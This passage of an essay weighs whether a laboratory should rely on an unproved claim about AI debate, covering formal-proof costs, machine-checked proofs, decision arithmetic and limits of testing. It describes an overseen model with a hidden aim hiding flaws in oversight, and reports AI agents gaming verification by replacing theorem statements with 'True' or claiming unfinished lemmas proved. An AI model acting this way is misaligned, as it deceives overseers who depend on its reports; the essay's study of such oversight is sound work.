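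The comparison is weakest where the overseen system could find the flaw. In cryptography, the people who vouch for a scheme are usually not those who would gain from breaking it. The laboratory's model may be better than any person at judging the claim about debate, and if it has a hidden aim, it would also gain the most from a flaw. Training gives it many chances to come across one. Researchers could plant known flaws and count how many the model reports, which would measure its ability to find them. But if the model could tell planted flaws from real ones, the test would not show whether it would report a flaw that served a hidden aim.

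Cryptographers have some experience with this problem, because intelligence agencies look for weaknesses and often keep what they find secret. The field's best protection has been other researchers, who also look for weaknesses and can build a reputation by publishing them. The laboratory could get some of the same protection by publishing its debate rules and its exact claim. It could also pay outside researchers, working with models from rival companies, for any flaw they report. Those models may share some of the same blind spots, and they could have hidden aims of their own. But a flaw would then stay secret only if every capable searcher missed it or chose not to report it.

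## What a proof costs and what it leaves uncertain

The laboratory could try to get its claim proved instead of paying outsiders to attack it. Someone would have to find an argument, write it in a formal language such as Lean, and run a program that checks it. Until recently, the writing alone took years for a large proof. With AI, the writing and checking now take little effort. AI has also made arguments easier to find, but nobody can say in advance how much effort it will take to prove a claim that may be false.

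### Two proofs from before AI

The most detailed accounts of the effort a proof takes come from software, where engineers prove that a program meets its specification. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) did this for an operating-system kernel, the program with unlimited access to a computer's hardware. Their kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20, nine of which went into general tools and libraries. The team expected proving a second kernel to take only about six person-years.

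Most of the effort went into facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that every reference points to an object of the right type. The team proved more than 150 of these. Many depend on one another, so a small change to the code could require a lot of new proof work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original effort.

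The work was useful long before the team finished it. By the time they began the proof about the C code, students using the kernel and people adapting it to new hardware had found 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple mistakes such as typing errors, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. An attempt to prove the claim about debate could also expose a gap in the rules while the staff can still change them.

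CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions, comes with a proof that the instructions behave as the C code requires. According to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the first version had 42,000 lines and took about three person-years of work over five years. A team quoted on the seL4 project's website tested compilers on randomly generated programs and used about six CPU-years testing CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested whose newest version they could not get to produce a wrong translation.

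### The price in 2026

In the years after seL4, verified critical software cost roughly $200 to $400 per line. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that proofs by AI agents cost a few dollars per line, though the cost varied a lot between algorithms and models. This is a large drop, but the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different kinds of software.

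Wang and colleagues rebuilt CompCert in Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many AI agents. The translated part now has 149,038 lines. Of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents, only three gave technical direction, and most of the rest were about organising the work. These agents had a complete proof to translate, whereas *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a new proof, for a program that turns other programs into machine instructions while they run. That proof took 29 days and is about 75 times as long as the code. The developers found that a proof's length matters much less for AI agents than its difficulty, because much of a long proof is easy.

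Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the main cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* that about 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the protocol's mathematics and another 5.3 million show that the compiled program carries it out correctly, instruction by instruction. The project took four weeks.

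Nobody had to read most of those lines, because Lean checked them. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that people have to trust about 26,000 lines describing the security goals and the processor's behaviour. The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review, which is some 65,000 lines if "codebase" means the Lean code. DeepMind's researchers write that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". The system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) verifies a library in hours, but it also needs a specification first, in the form of a formal description of what the library's functions must do.

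Few prices for this work have been published. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that DeepMind did not disclose what the Signal project cost. Prices are even scarcer for proofs of open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* If every agent ran throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time. The nearest thing to a price comes from the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan, who says in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* that companies like OpenAI spend millions of dollars' worth of computing and energy on such proofs.

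Proving the laboratory's claim is more like proving an open conjecture than verifying Signal's code. Engineers who verify a program usually expect the theorem to be true, and if it is false they correct the program. A search for a proof of an open conjecture can fail, as it did for 78 of the 87 conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had picked as promising. But the laboratory has an advantage over mathematicians because it can change the rules of its debates until it gets a claim that somebody can prove.

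Claims about debate belong to complexity theory. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that formal proofs in this field may be very long compared with the human versions, and that this is why few of the field's theorems have been formalized in Lean. This length would have been a serious obstacle when people wrote every line, but it probably isn't one for AI agents if the experience with SafeJIT carries over.

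### What checking added to the Riemann proof

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales was not satisfied with 99%, so in January 2003 he announced a project to have a machine check the proof. He finished it in August 2014.

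In November 2026, before anyone had verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard gave it a 98 to 99% chance of being correct. The check took a day because Levent Alpöge had released the proof in Lean. Maynard had warned that the check must also establish that the Lean code proves the intended hypothesis. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had raised the same issue eight days before the release, in a list of four questions to ask about any Lean proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers answered them.

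| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Used the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent programs compared its final theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Ran Lean's own checker and several others, in different programming languages |

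The statement is short. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are spread out:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit their argument. Loeffler and Stoll also proved a classical theorem about primes in the same project, which is some evidence that their definitions are right, since wrong definitions would probably have hindered that proof.

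A short statement can still mislead if someone has altered the definitions behind it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) therefore compared all 8,322 Mathlib files with the official ones, byte for byte. He also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers worked on a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes, so no program hidden in the source code could interfere with them. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes on a large server, and con-leche took just over three minutes.

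Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A third checker reached its step limit in five of the 175,187 modules, but passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. The community's certificate covers only the original hypothesis, although the code also contains a proof of a generalisation.

Suppose that Maynard's doubt was 2%, and that all these checks together would have let a faulty proof through one time in 1,000. The remaining doubt is then

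$$\frac{0.02\times 0.001}{0.98+0.02\times 0.001}\approx 0.00002,$$

or about one in 50,000. The one in 1,000 is only a guess for the sake of the example, but Sutherland himself puts the chance that something is wrong at about zero. The laboratory cannot buy the same improvement for its own 99%. Maynard and the Kepler referees were judging a proof that already existed, and a machine could finish the job. The laboratory's experts are judging a claim for which there is nothing yet to check.

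### What can still be wrong

The formal statement may be wrong, as it was for some of the OEIS conjectures. When Wang and colleagues had AI agents translate CompCert's definitions and theorem statements into Lean, everything compiled. An audit then found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. Without the audit, other agents would have proved all 1,091 and reported success. The project went through 11 broad rounds of review.

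A correct theorem can also be weaker than the announcement suggests. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists. The existence of this physics theory is part of another Millennium Prize problem. A hostile blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the proof establishes only "weak existence", meaning roughly that a series of approximations has some limit. The official problem description does not accept this as a solution unless the solver also proves certain properties of the limit. The post identifies no mistake in the Lean code, but argues that readers of the press release would think the code proves more than it does.

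Attackers look for behavior that a security proof does not cover. In 2005 researchers proved the security of the message exchange that a device uses to join a protected Wi-Fi network and agree on a key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which resets a counter and can let the attacker read the traffic. The attack does not contradict the proof, because the attacker never learns the key and the proof did not cover when a device should install it.

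Even with the right specification, unverified parts of a system can fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, in each of which several computers cooperate to store data or answer requests. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. Most were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, where the proofs had relied on false assumptions, and none were in the verified protocols.

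Developers usually list what they have left out of a proof. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, states that it did not verify 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code, and the 2009 proof also assumes that the compiler and the hardware work. DeepMind's proof covers a small test program linked to Signal's library, not the whole app, and excludes the generation of keys. In the laboratory, the unverified parts would include the software that chooses the critic's random sub-claim. The protocol of Li and colleagues is sound only if the author cannot predict that choice. The theorem would still be true if an author had worked out how the random-number generator behaves, but that author could put its lies where the critic would not look.

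Proofs that only people have checked are less reliable. OCB2 is a method of encrypting messages so that the recipient can detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge a message after seeing the encryption of just one other message, and further work soon broke its secrecy as well. The proof had applied a result about one component to a case the result did not cover. Specialists missed this error for 14 years, but a proof-checker would have rejected the step. Cryptographers also found an error in the security proof of KINDI, an early candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition. The laboratory should therefore not treat a paper proof about debate as conclusive, particularly if only a few people have read it.

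Proof-checkers have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that people had found very few serious ones in Lean over many years, until AI models became good at looking for them. A short burst of discoveries followed in 2026, in Lean's central checking program and in several others. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of producing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent do so unless asked to.

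The usual protection is to run several checkers, since different programs seldom have the same bug. A public comparison site now lists 36 for Lean. Breitner wanted a stronger guarantee, so he built con-leche, which comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a false proof. This also answers worries about the logic on which Lean is based. The guarantee is not absolute, because a machine had to check that proof too. Still, the Riemann proof could now be wrong only if every checker had missed the same error. The laboratory has far more reason to worry about its specification and the software around it.

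### A proof that nobody understands

Maynard says in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he released the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. If the laboratory's model proved the claim about debate in a similar way, the staff would have to decide whether to act on a proof that none of them could follow.

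People could reasonably rely on the theorem without understanding its proof. Large software proofs were already too complex for any one person to grasp before AI wrote them. No member of the seL4 team could keep the whole proof in mind, and few CompCert users have read any of its proof. Both groups trust the proofs because a checker has verified them. The Kepler referees tried for four years to understand a proof well enough to certify it, and a machine did better without understanding it. People also don't have to take the author's word for the theorem, since anyone with enough computer memory can download the Riemann proof and run a checker on it.

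People who understand a proof learn more from it than that its conclusion is true. Suppose the theorem says that a critic with as much computing power as the author can always find a false sub-claim. The staff will want to know what happens if the critic has only half as much. Someone who understands the proof may see at once whether the guarantee weakens gradually or collapses. If the proof is 17 million lines that nobody understands, the staff can only ask the model for another theorem, about a critic with half the power. The model may produce one easily, but somebody has to think of the question first, and the people who proved Wi-Fi's key exchange secure did not ask about installing a key twice.

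Some researchers value a proof mainly as evidence that designers understand their system. A proof that nobody can read gives no such evidence, so it supports the scheme less than a readable proof would, though it supports the theorem just as strongly. This matters most when conditions change, as the laboratory's will with every new model.

People can also come to understand a proof after it has been produced. When OpenAI's Yang–Mills code came out without the 1,147-page document that explains it, other groups began using AI agents within hours to write their own explanations. The laboratory could pay for the same work. It would need people to test the explanation, for example by using it to predict which changes to the debate rules would break the theorem, then asking for proofs or counterexamples to check the predictions. An explanation that a model wrote to please its readers would probably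 fail such a test.

### Why people must own the specification

The AI that writes a proof should not also decide what to prove. *SafeJIT* warns that a model of a system is a weak point if the proof's author chose it, whether that author is a person or an AI. An honest author may pick convenient definitions without noticing what they leave out, and an author with a hidden aim could pick misleading ones on purpose. A project like DeepMind's, with 26,000 trusted lines, could easily contain a misleading definition.

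AI agents' own reports are a poor safeguard. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built verified programs for checking other software's answers. One of their tools reported complete success although its definitions would have allowed a false proof. Another passed verification but could still print the wrong verdict. Both times, the agent's checks found nothing wrong, and independent review or testing caught the fault. During the SafeJIT project, an agent reported a lemma as proved although it still contained a placeholder for a missing proof. The agent found and fixed this in the next step.

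Part of the remedy can be automated. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which uses agents to prove that computer tasks meet their deadlines, audits every finished proof in a separate process. The audit confirms that the agent has not altered the lemma and that the proof contains only legitimate steps, but it cannot establish whether the original specification was good.

People have to judge whether a specification is adequate, though they need not write every line of it themselves. For the Signal project, researchers drafted the specifications together with AI models, and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every one. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. This test would have exposed a specification too weak to exclude those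 bugs. The SafeJIT developers ran their formal model alongside the real program on every test they had, and found most of the model's mistakes in seconds.

The laboratory could test its own specification in similar ways. Its claim begins "For every question in class *C*", and if the formal definition of *C* accidentally excludes every question, the claim is true but useless. The staff should therefore ask for proofs that particular questions belong to *C*, including some that resemble their real ones. They can also use the false claim about a number's factors as Signal's old bugs were used. If someone widens *C* to include the question about factors, the laboratory's claim should become false, and the model should be able to prove that it is false, assuming that factoring is hard. If the model can still prove the laboratory's claim, the definition of the critic probably allows it powers that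 no real critic will have.

This work is manageable because the statement of a claim about debate might fill only a few pages, even if its proof fills millions of lines. The staff should finish it before the model begins to search for a proof, because afterwards they will be under pressure to accept whatever the model can prove. Suppose the model reports that it could prove the claim only with one extra condition. That condition may be harmless, or it may exclude exactly the arguments that a dishonest author would use, so the staff should examine the new version as carefully as the old one.

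## When the cost of failure makes a proof worth its price

Once the laboratory's staff have stated the claim exactly and roughly estimated how likely it is to be true and how much a proof would cost, they can decide whether to rely on the claim now, fund a proof attempt first, or do without the claim. The decision depends mainly on how much they would lose if the claim turned out to be false.

### The calculation

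The laboratory can always fall back on the protocol of Li and colleagues, which needs no unproved claim but rejects many good papers. Let *B* be the benefit, over a year, of relying on the unproved claim instead, and let *L* be the loss if sabotaged research gets through and does serious damage. A false claim does not make that loss certain, because the model may be honest or someone may notice the sabotage. So let *h* be the chance that a false claim leads to the loss. With a credence of *p*, relying beats not relying when

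$$B>(1-p)\,h\,L.$$

Suppose *p* is 0.99, *h* is 0.1 and *B* is $50 million. The expected loss is then one-thousandth of *L*, so it equals the benefit when *L* is $50 billion. If *L* is larger, the laboratory should not rely on the claim as it stands.

A proof attempt costs *C* in money and *D* in delay. Let *C* be $2 million and *D* $1 million, which is about a week of the benefit, and let *s*, the chance that the attempt settles the claim one way or the other, be 0.5. If the laboratory would otherwise rely on the claim, a proof would not change what it does. The attempt pays only by exposing a false claim, which happens with probability *s*(1 − *p*). The laboratory then avoids an expected loss of *hL* but gives up the benefit *B*. The attempt is therefore worth making when

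$$s(1-p)(hL-B)>C+D.$$

Here the left side is 0.005 × (0.1*L* − $50 million), which exceeds $3 million once *L* exceeds $6.5 billion. If *L* is below $6.5 billion, the laboratory should rely on the claim without attempting a proof. If *L* is between $6.5 billion and $50 billion, it should attempt a proof first, and still rely on the claim if the attempt is inconclusive.

If failure would cost more than $50 billion, relying on the claim makes sense only with a proof. Trying to prove the claim is still a good investment, because the attempt has a 49.5% chance of producing a proof that would make the $50 million benefit available. That chance is worth about $25 million on average.

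The table shows how these limits move. The 97.6% is the laboratory's credence after it allows for doubts about its AI predictor.

| Credence | Cost of attempt and delay | Rely without a proof | Attempt a proof first | Rely only with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $3 million | Below $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion to $50 billion | Above $50 billion |
| 97.6% | $3 million | Below $3 billion | $3 billion to $21 billion | Above $21 billion |
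| 90% | $3 million | Below $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion to $5 billion | Above $5 billion |
| 99% | $0.3 million | Below $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion to $50 billion | Above $50 billion |
| 90% | $0.3 million | Below $0.56 billion | $0.56 billion to $5 billion | Above $5 billion |

Cheaper proofs make an attempt worthwhile at lower stakes, but they do not make it safer to rely on an unproved claim, so the upper limit does not change. If AI cuts the cost of the work tenfold but the delay still costs $1 million, the lower limit falls from $6.5 billion to $2.9 billion, not to $1.1 billion. The upper limit depends heavily on the credence. For a loss of $20 billion, the laboratory can rely on the claim at a credence of 99% but not at 90%, and it would need about 300 settled claims without an error to show that its 99% is justified.

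The calculation also assumes that an attempt is as likely to settle a false claim as a true one, so an attempt that settles nothing leaves the credence at 99%. That assumption may be wrong. Suppose the provers would find a proof 90% of the time if the claim were true, but would never find a refutation if it were false. Their failure should then lower the credence to about 91%, and the laboratory should stop relying on the claim if the possible loss is more than about $5.5 billion. The staff should therefore ask the provers to estimate their chance of success before they start, because a failure could bias the estimate.

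### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far the calculation treats a proof as removing all risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why no argument can do that. When a report puts a tiny probability on a catastrophe, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

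$$\Pr(X)=\Pr(X\mid A)\Pr(A)+\Pr(X\mid \neg A)\Pr(\neg A).$$

Suppose the report's figure for the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

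A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a flaw in a safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A key analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using about 30 steps of reasoning, some of which relied on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions. Tegmark, who later co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, and Nick Bostrom noticed that this evidence was weaker than it looked, because nobody would be alive to observe a planet that had not survived. They repaired the argument and got an even lower risk, but by then the accelerator had run for five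 years with the flaw uncorrected.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a far smaller number from the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who put the odds that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole below 10<sup>−40</sup>. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure. Mangano's published safety analysis with Steven Giddings is more convincing because it has several layers. It argues that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge and so be easy to stop, and that if both claims were wrong, natural collisions would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of structure because each argument still applies if the previous one fails.

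A proof is the extreme case of a reassuring report, because it puts the risk at zero if everything in it is right, but the second term of the formula remains. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Checking a proof by machine removes nearly all the calculation errors but does little about the other two kinds. For example, the American designers of a 1954 nuclear test made no relevant calculation errors, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted four to eight million.

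The second term is hard to estimate for a proof. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that learning a proof is wrong doesn't tell you whether the system fails often or hardly ever. There is also no good data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that engineers did not collect it.

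Suppose the laboratory puts the chance that its real debaters, judges and questions do not match those in the theorem at roughly 5%, and that a mismatch is as dangerous as a false claim. Adding the 1% doubt about the mathematics brings the total doubt to about 6%, so the laboratory can rely on the scheme without a proof only if the possible loss is below about $8.4 billion. A proof would remove only the 1% doubt, raising the limit to $10 billion. Attempting one is worth the $3 million cost only if the possible loss is between $6.5 billion and about $8.8 billion. Cutting the doubt about the match from 5% to 1% would let the laboratory rely on the unproved claim for losses of up to $25 billion. A team with these estimates should spend more on studying its judges and training than on proving the theorem.

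### What testing can establish

The obvious way to study the match is to run trial debates. If a disaster would cost $50 billion, the laboratory can accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of one per year, or about 1 in 365,000 for each nightly paper. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 1.1 million trials without a failure to support the nightly figure. If the loss were $5 trillion, it would need about 110 million.

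*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) discusses a flight-control program that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years, and one failure is far too little data for a reliable estimate.

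Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from records of how one experimental program's failure rate fell as its developers removed faults. They projected that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one military system they studied, testers needed about 12 times as much running time to make the program 3.6 times as reliable.

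They also worked out what a clean record is worth to someone with no other evidence. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, the probability is 1/2, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting a billion hours is one in a million. To promise more, an engineer needs strong reasons for confidence before the test begins. A design method's past success provides less of that confidence than one might expect. If a method has produced ten adequate systems out of ten, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the chance that the next system will be adequate is 11/12, or about 92%.

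Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that are used rarely but can be tested quickly, because a short trial can cover centuries of use. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test could meet the aircraft standard after 1.3 years of testing. The laboratory's model also produces only one paper a day, but a trial debate takes much longer than a tenth of a second, and the testers must know which papers are right. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, cheap computers had made huge simulated tests possible, and the main doubt had shifted to whether the testing software marked the answers correctly. The laboratory wants debate because it has no reliable way to mark the answers to its hardest questions.

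Trials remain useful at lower stakes. A few thousand debates on questions with known answers could show that judges are wrong 5% of the time rather than 0.1%, and the laboratory would want to know that before spending anything on a proof.

### How sure is sure enough

Rearranging the first formula gives the credence that the laboratory needs before it relies on the claim without a proof:

$$p>1-\frac{B}{hL}.$$

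With the same benefit of $50 million and the same *h* of 0.1, the requirement rises steeply with the possible loss.

| Possible loss | Credence needed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | 95% |
| $50 billion | 99% |
| $500 billion | 99.9% |
| $5 trillion | 99.99% |

Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether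 they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

Rudner concluded that scientists cannot avoid making ethical judgements in their work. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey disagreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The same probability might be high enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, so no single verdict of "accepted" could suit every use, and the scientist who tests the batch may not know who will receive it.

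Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, which also requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Philosophers still disagree about who was right. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends a stronger version of Rudner's argument for scientists who advise governments. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen maintains that nobody has refuted Jeffrey's objection.

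The laboratory should follow Jeffrey and have its experts report a probability. If they announce that the claim is "established", a colleague may later use it for something far more dangerous than they had in mind. If they report 99%, the colleague can see from the table that this is enough when the potential loss is $10 billion but not when it is $500 billion. But Rudner was right that the stakes affect the experts' work, because they have to decide when to stop looking for a flaw. A week's search that is adequate for a $1 billion decision is too short for a $500 billion one, so the experts should also report how hard they looked.

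### Losses with no upper limit

Treating the worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, as infinite losses does not justify insisting on a proof, though people often argue this way because no dollar figure seems adequate. Any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, and a proof leaves some chance that its specification is wrong, so this reasoning rules out using the scheme even with a proof. Refusing to use the scheme may also carry some chance of the same catastrophe, for instance if it delays research that would have prevented it. If so, every option has an infinite expected loss, and the calculation cannot rank them.

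Another approach, which statisticians call the minimax rule, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey describes it as advice for an extreme pessimist. The rule forbids relying on a proved claim as well as an unproved one, because in the worst case the proof does not fit the real system. People who demand proof therefore still need the probabilities. They have to argue that a proof makes the catastrophe much less likely, and that it reduces the probability more than anything else the same money could buy.

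Very large finite losses are easier to handle. Suppose the loss is $105 trillion, one year of the world's output by Tegmark and Omohundro's figure. To justify taking the risk for a benefit of $50 million a year, the laboratory would need a credence of 99.9995% that the scheme works. Nobody has a record of settled claims long enough to support such a number. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the doubt remaining about the Riemann proof might be one in 50,000, which would also be about four times too large. The benefit would therefore be too small to justify the risk, with or without a proof.

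Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that someone can imagine leading to disaster. Their example is dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of destroying the world. *Not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two imaginary risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related worry that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands burdensome precautions merely by naming a large enough loss. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are not tiny. The laboratory's figure isn't tiny either, because a 1% doubt multiplied by a 10% chance of harm comes to 1 in 1,000.

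### The cost of waiting

Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Littlewood and Strigini, who are sceptical of most claims of extreme reliability, accept that a moderately reliable surgical robot could make patients safer if human surgeons make many mistakes or cannot operate at all. They also note that computers in aircraft can protect passengers from some pilot errors. In such cases, a regulator who waits for proof leaves people exposed to risks that the system could have reduced.

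The same is true of the laboratory if its overnight papers are about AI safety. When the benefit and the loss are of the same kind, the staff can compare them without giving either a money value. Suppose that the papers would lower the chance of a catastrophe elsewhere in the world by 0.2 percentage points a year, and that relying on the unproved claim adds a risk of 0.1 points. The laboratory should then rely on the claim, even though the possible loss is enormous. A proof attempt would reduce the risk by about 0.05 points on average, while each month of waiting loses about 0.017 points of the papers' benefit. The laboratory should therefore be willing to wait about three months for the attempt, but not a year.

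If the papers would lower the risk by only 0.05 points a year, relying on the unproved claim would do more harm than good. The argument from delay therefore depends on an estimate that the laboratory has strong reasons to exaggerate. Its staff want to use their model, and a competitor's progress can make any delay look dangerous. Ord and colleagues warn that people who hope for a particular answer tend to build models that give it. They suggest assigning one team to make the best estimate and another to argue that the danger is real, with several rounds of criticism between them. In the laboratory's case, the second team should challenge the estimated benefits as hard as the estimated risks.

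### What a second safeguard buys

Engineers who cannot show that one safeguard is reliable enough often add another. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers had to use other safeguards to provide the rest of the safety they needed.

The bound that Littlewood and Rushby proved for the Sizewell B reactor multiplies the complex shutdown system's failure rate, *p*<sub>A</sub>, by the probability *p*<sub>B</sub> that the simple one has any design fault. Their proof makes the pessimistic assumption that a faulty simple system fails whenever the complex one does. Both can then fail on a demand only if the simple system has a fault *and* that demand defeats the complex one. A design fault is either there or not, whatever demand comes next, so its presence gives no information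 about how the complex system will handle a particular demand. That makes it legitimate to multiply:

$$\Pr(\text{both fail})\le p_A\times p_B=\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

The same multiplication is wrong for two complex systems, because they tend to fail on the same difficult demands. In Butler and Finelli's example, a computer runs three versions of a program once a second and takes a majority vote, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million, but if they don't fail independently, it could be as high as 1 in 100. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

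Littlewood and Rushby need several conditions for their bound:

- Either safeguard can make the system safe without the other's help.
- The demands arrive at random, with no opponent choosing them.
- The second safeguard is simple enough that it might plausibly have no design fault.
- The two share hardly any machinery.
- The assessors allow separately for mistakes that affect both, such as a wrong idea of what counts as dangerous.

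A 2005 Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London shows what can happen when the first condition fails. Faults in the computers that moved fuel between tanks left two engines' tanks empty, and those engines stopped although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. An independent device monitored the fuel levels, but the designers had set the warning computer to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed completely. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. If the laboratory adds a monitor to its debates, nobody should be able to overrule it on the grounds that the debate went well.

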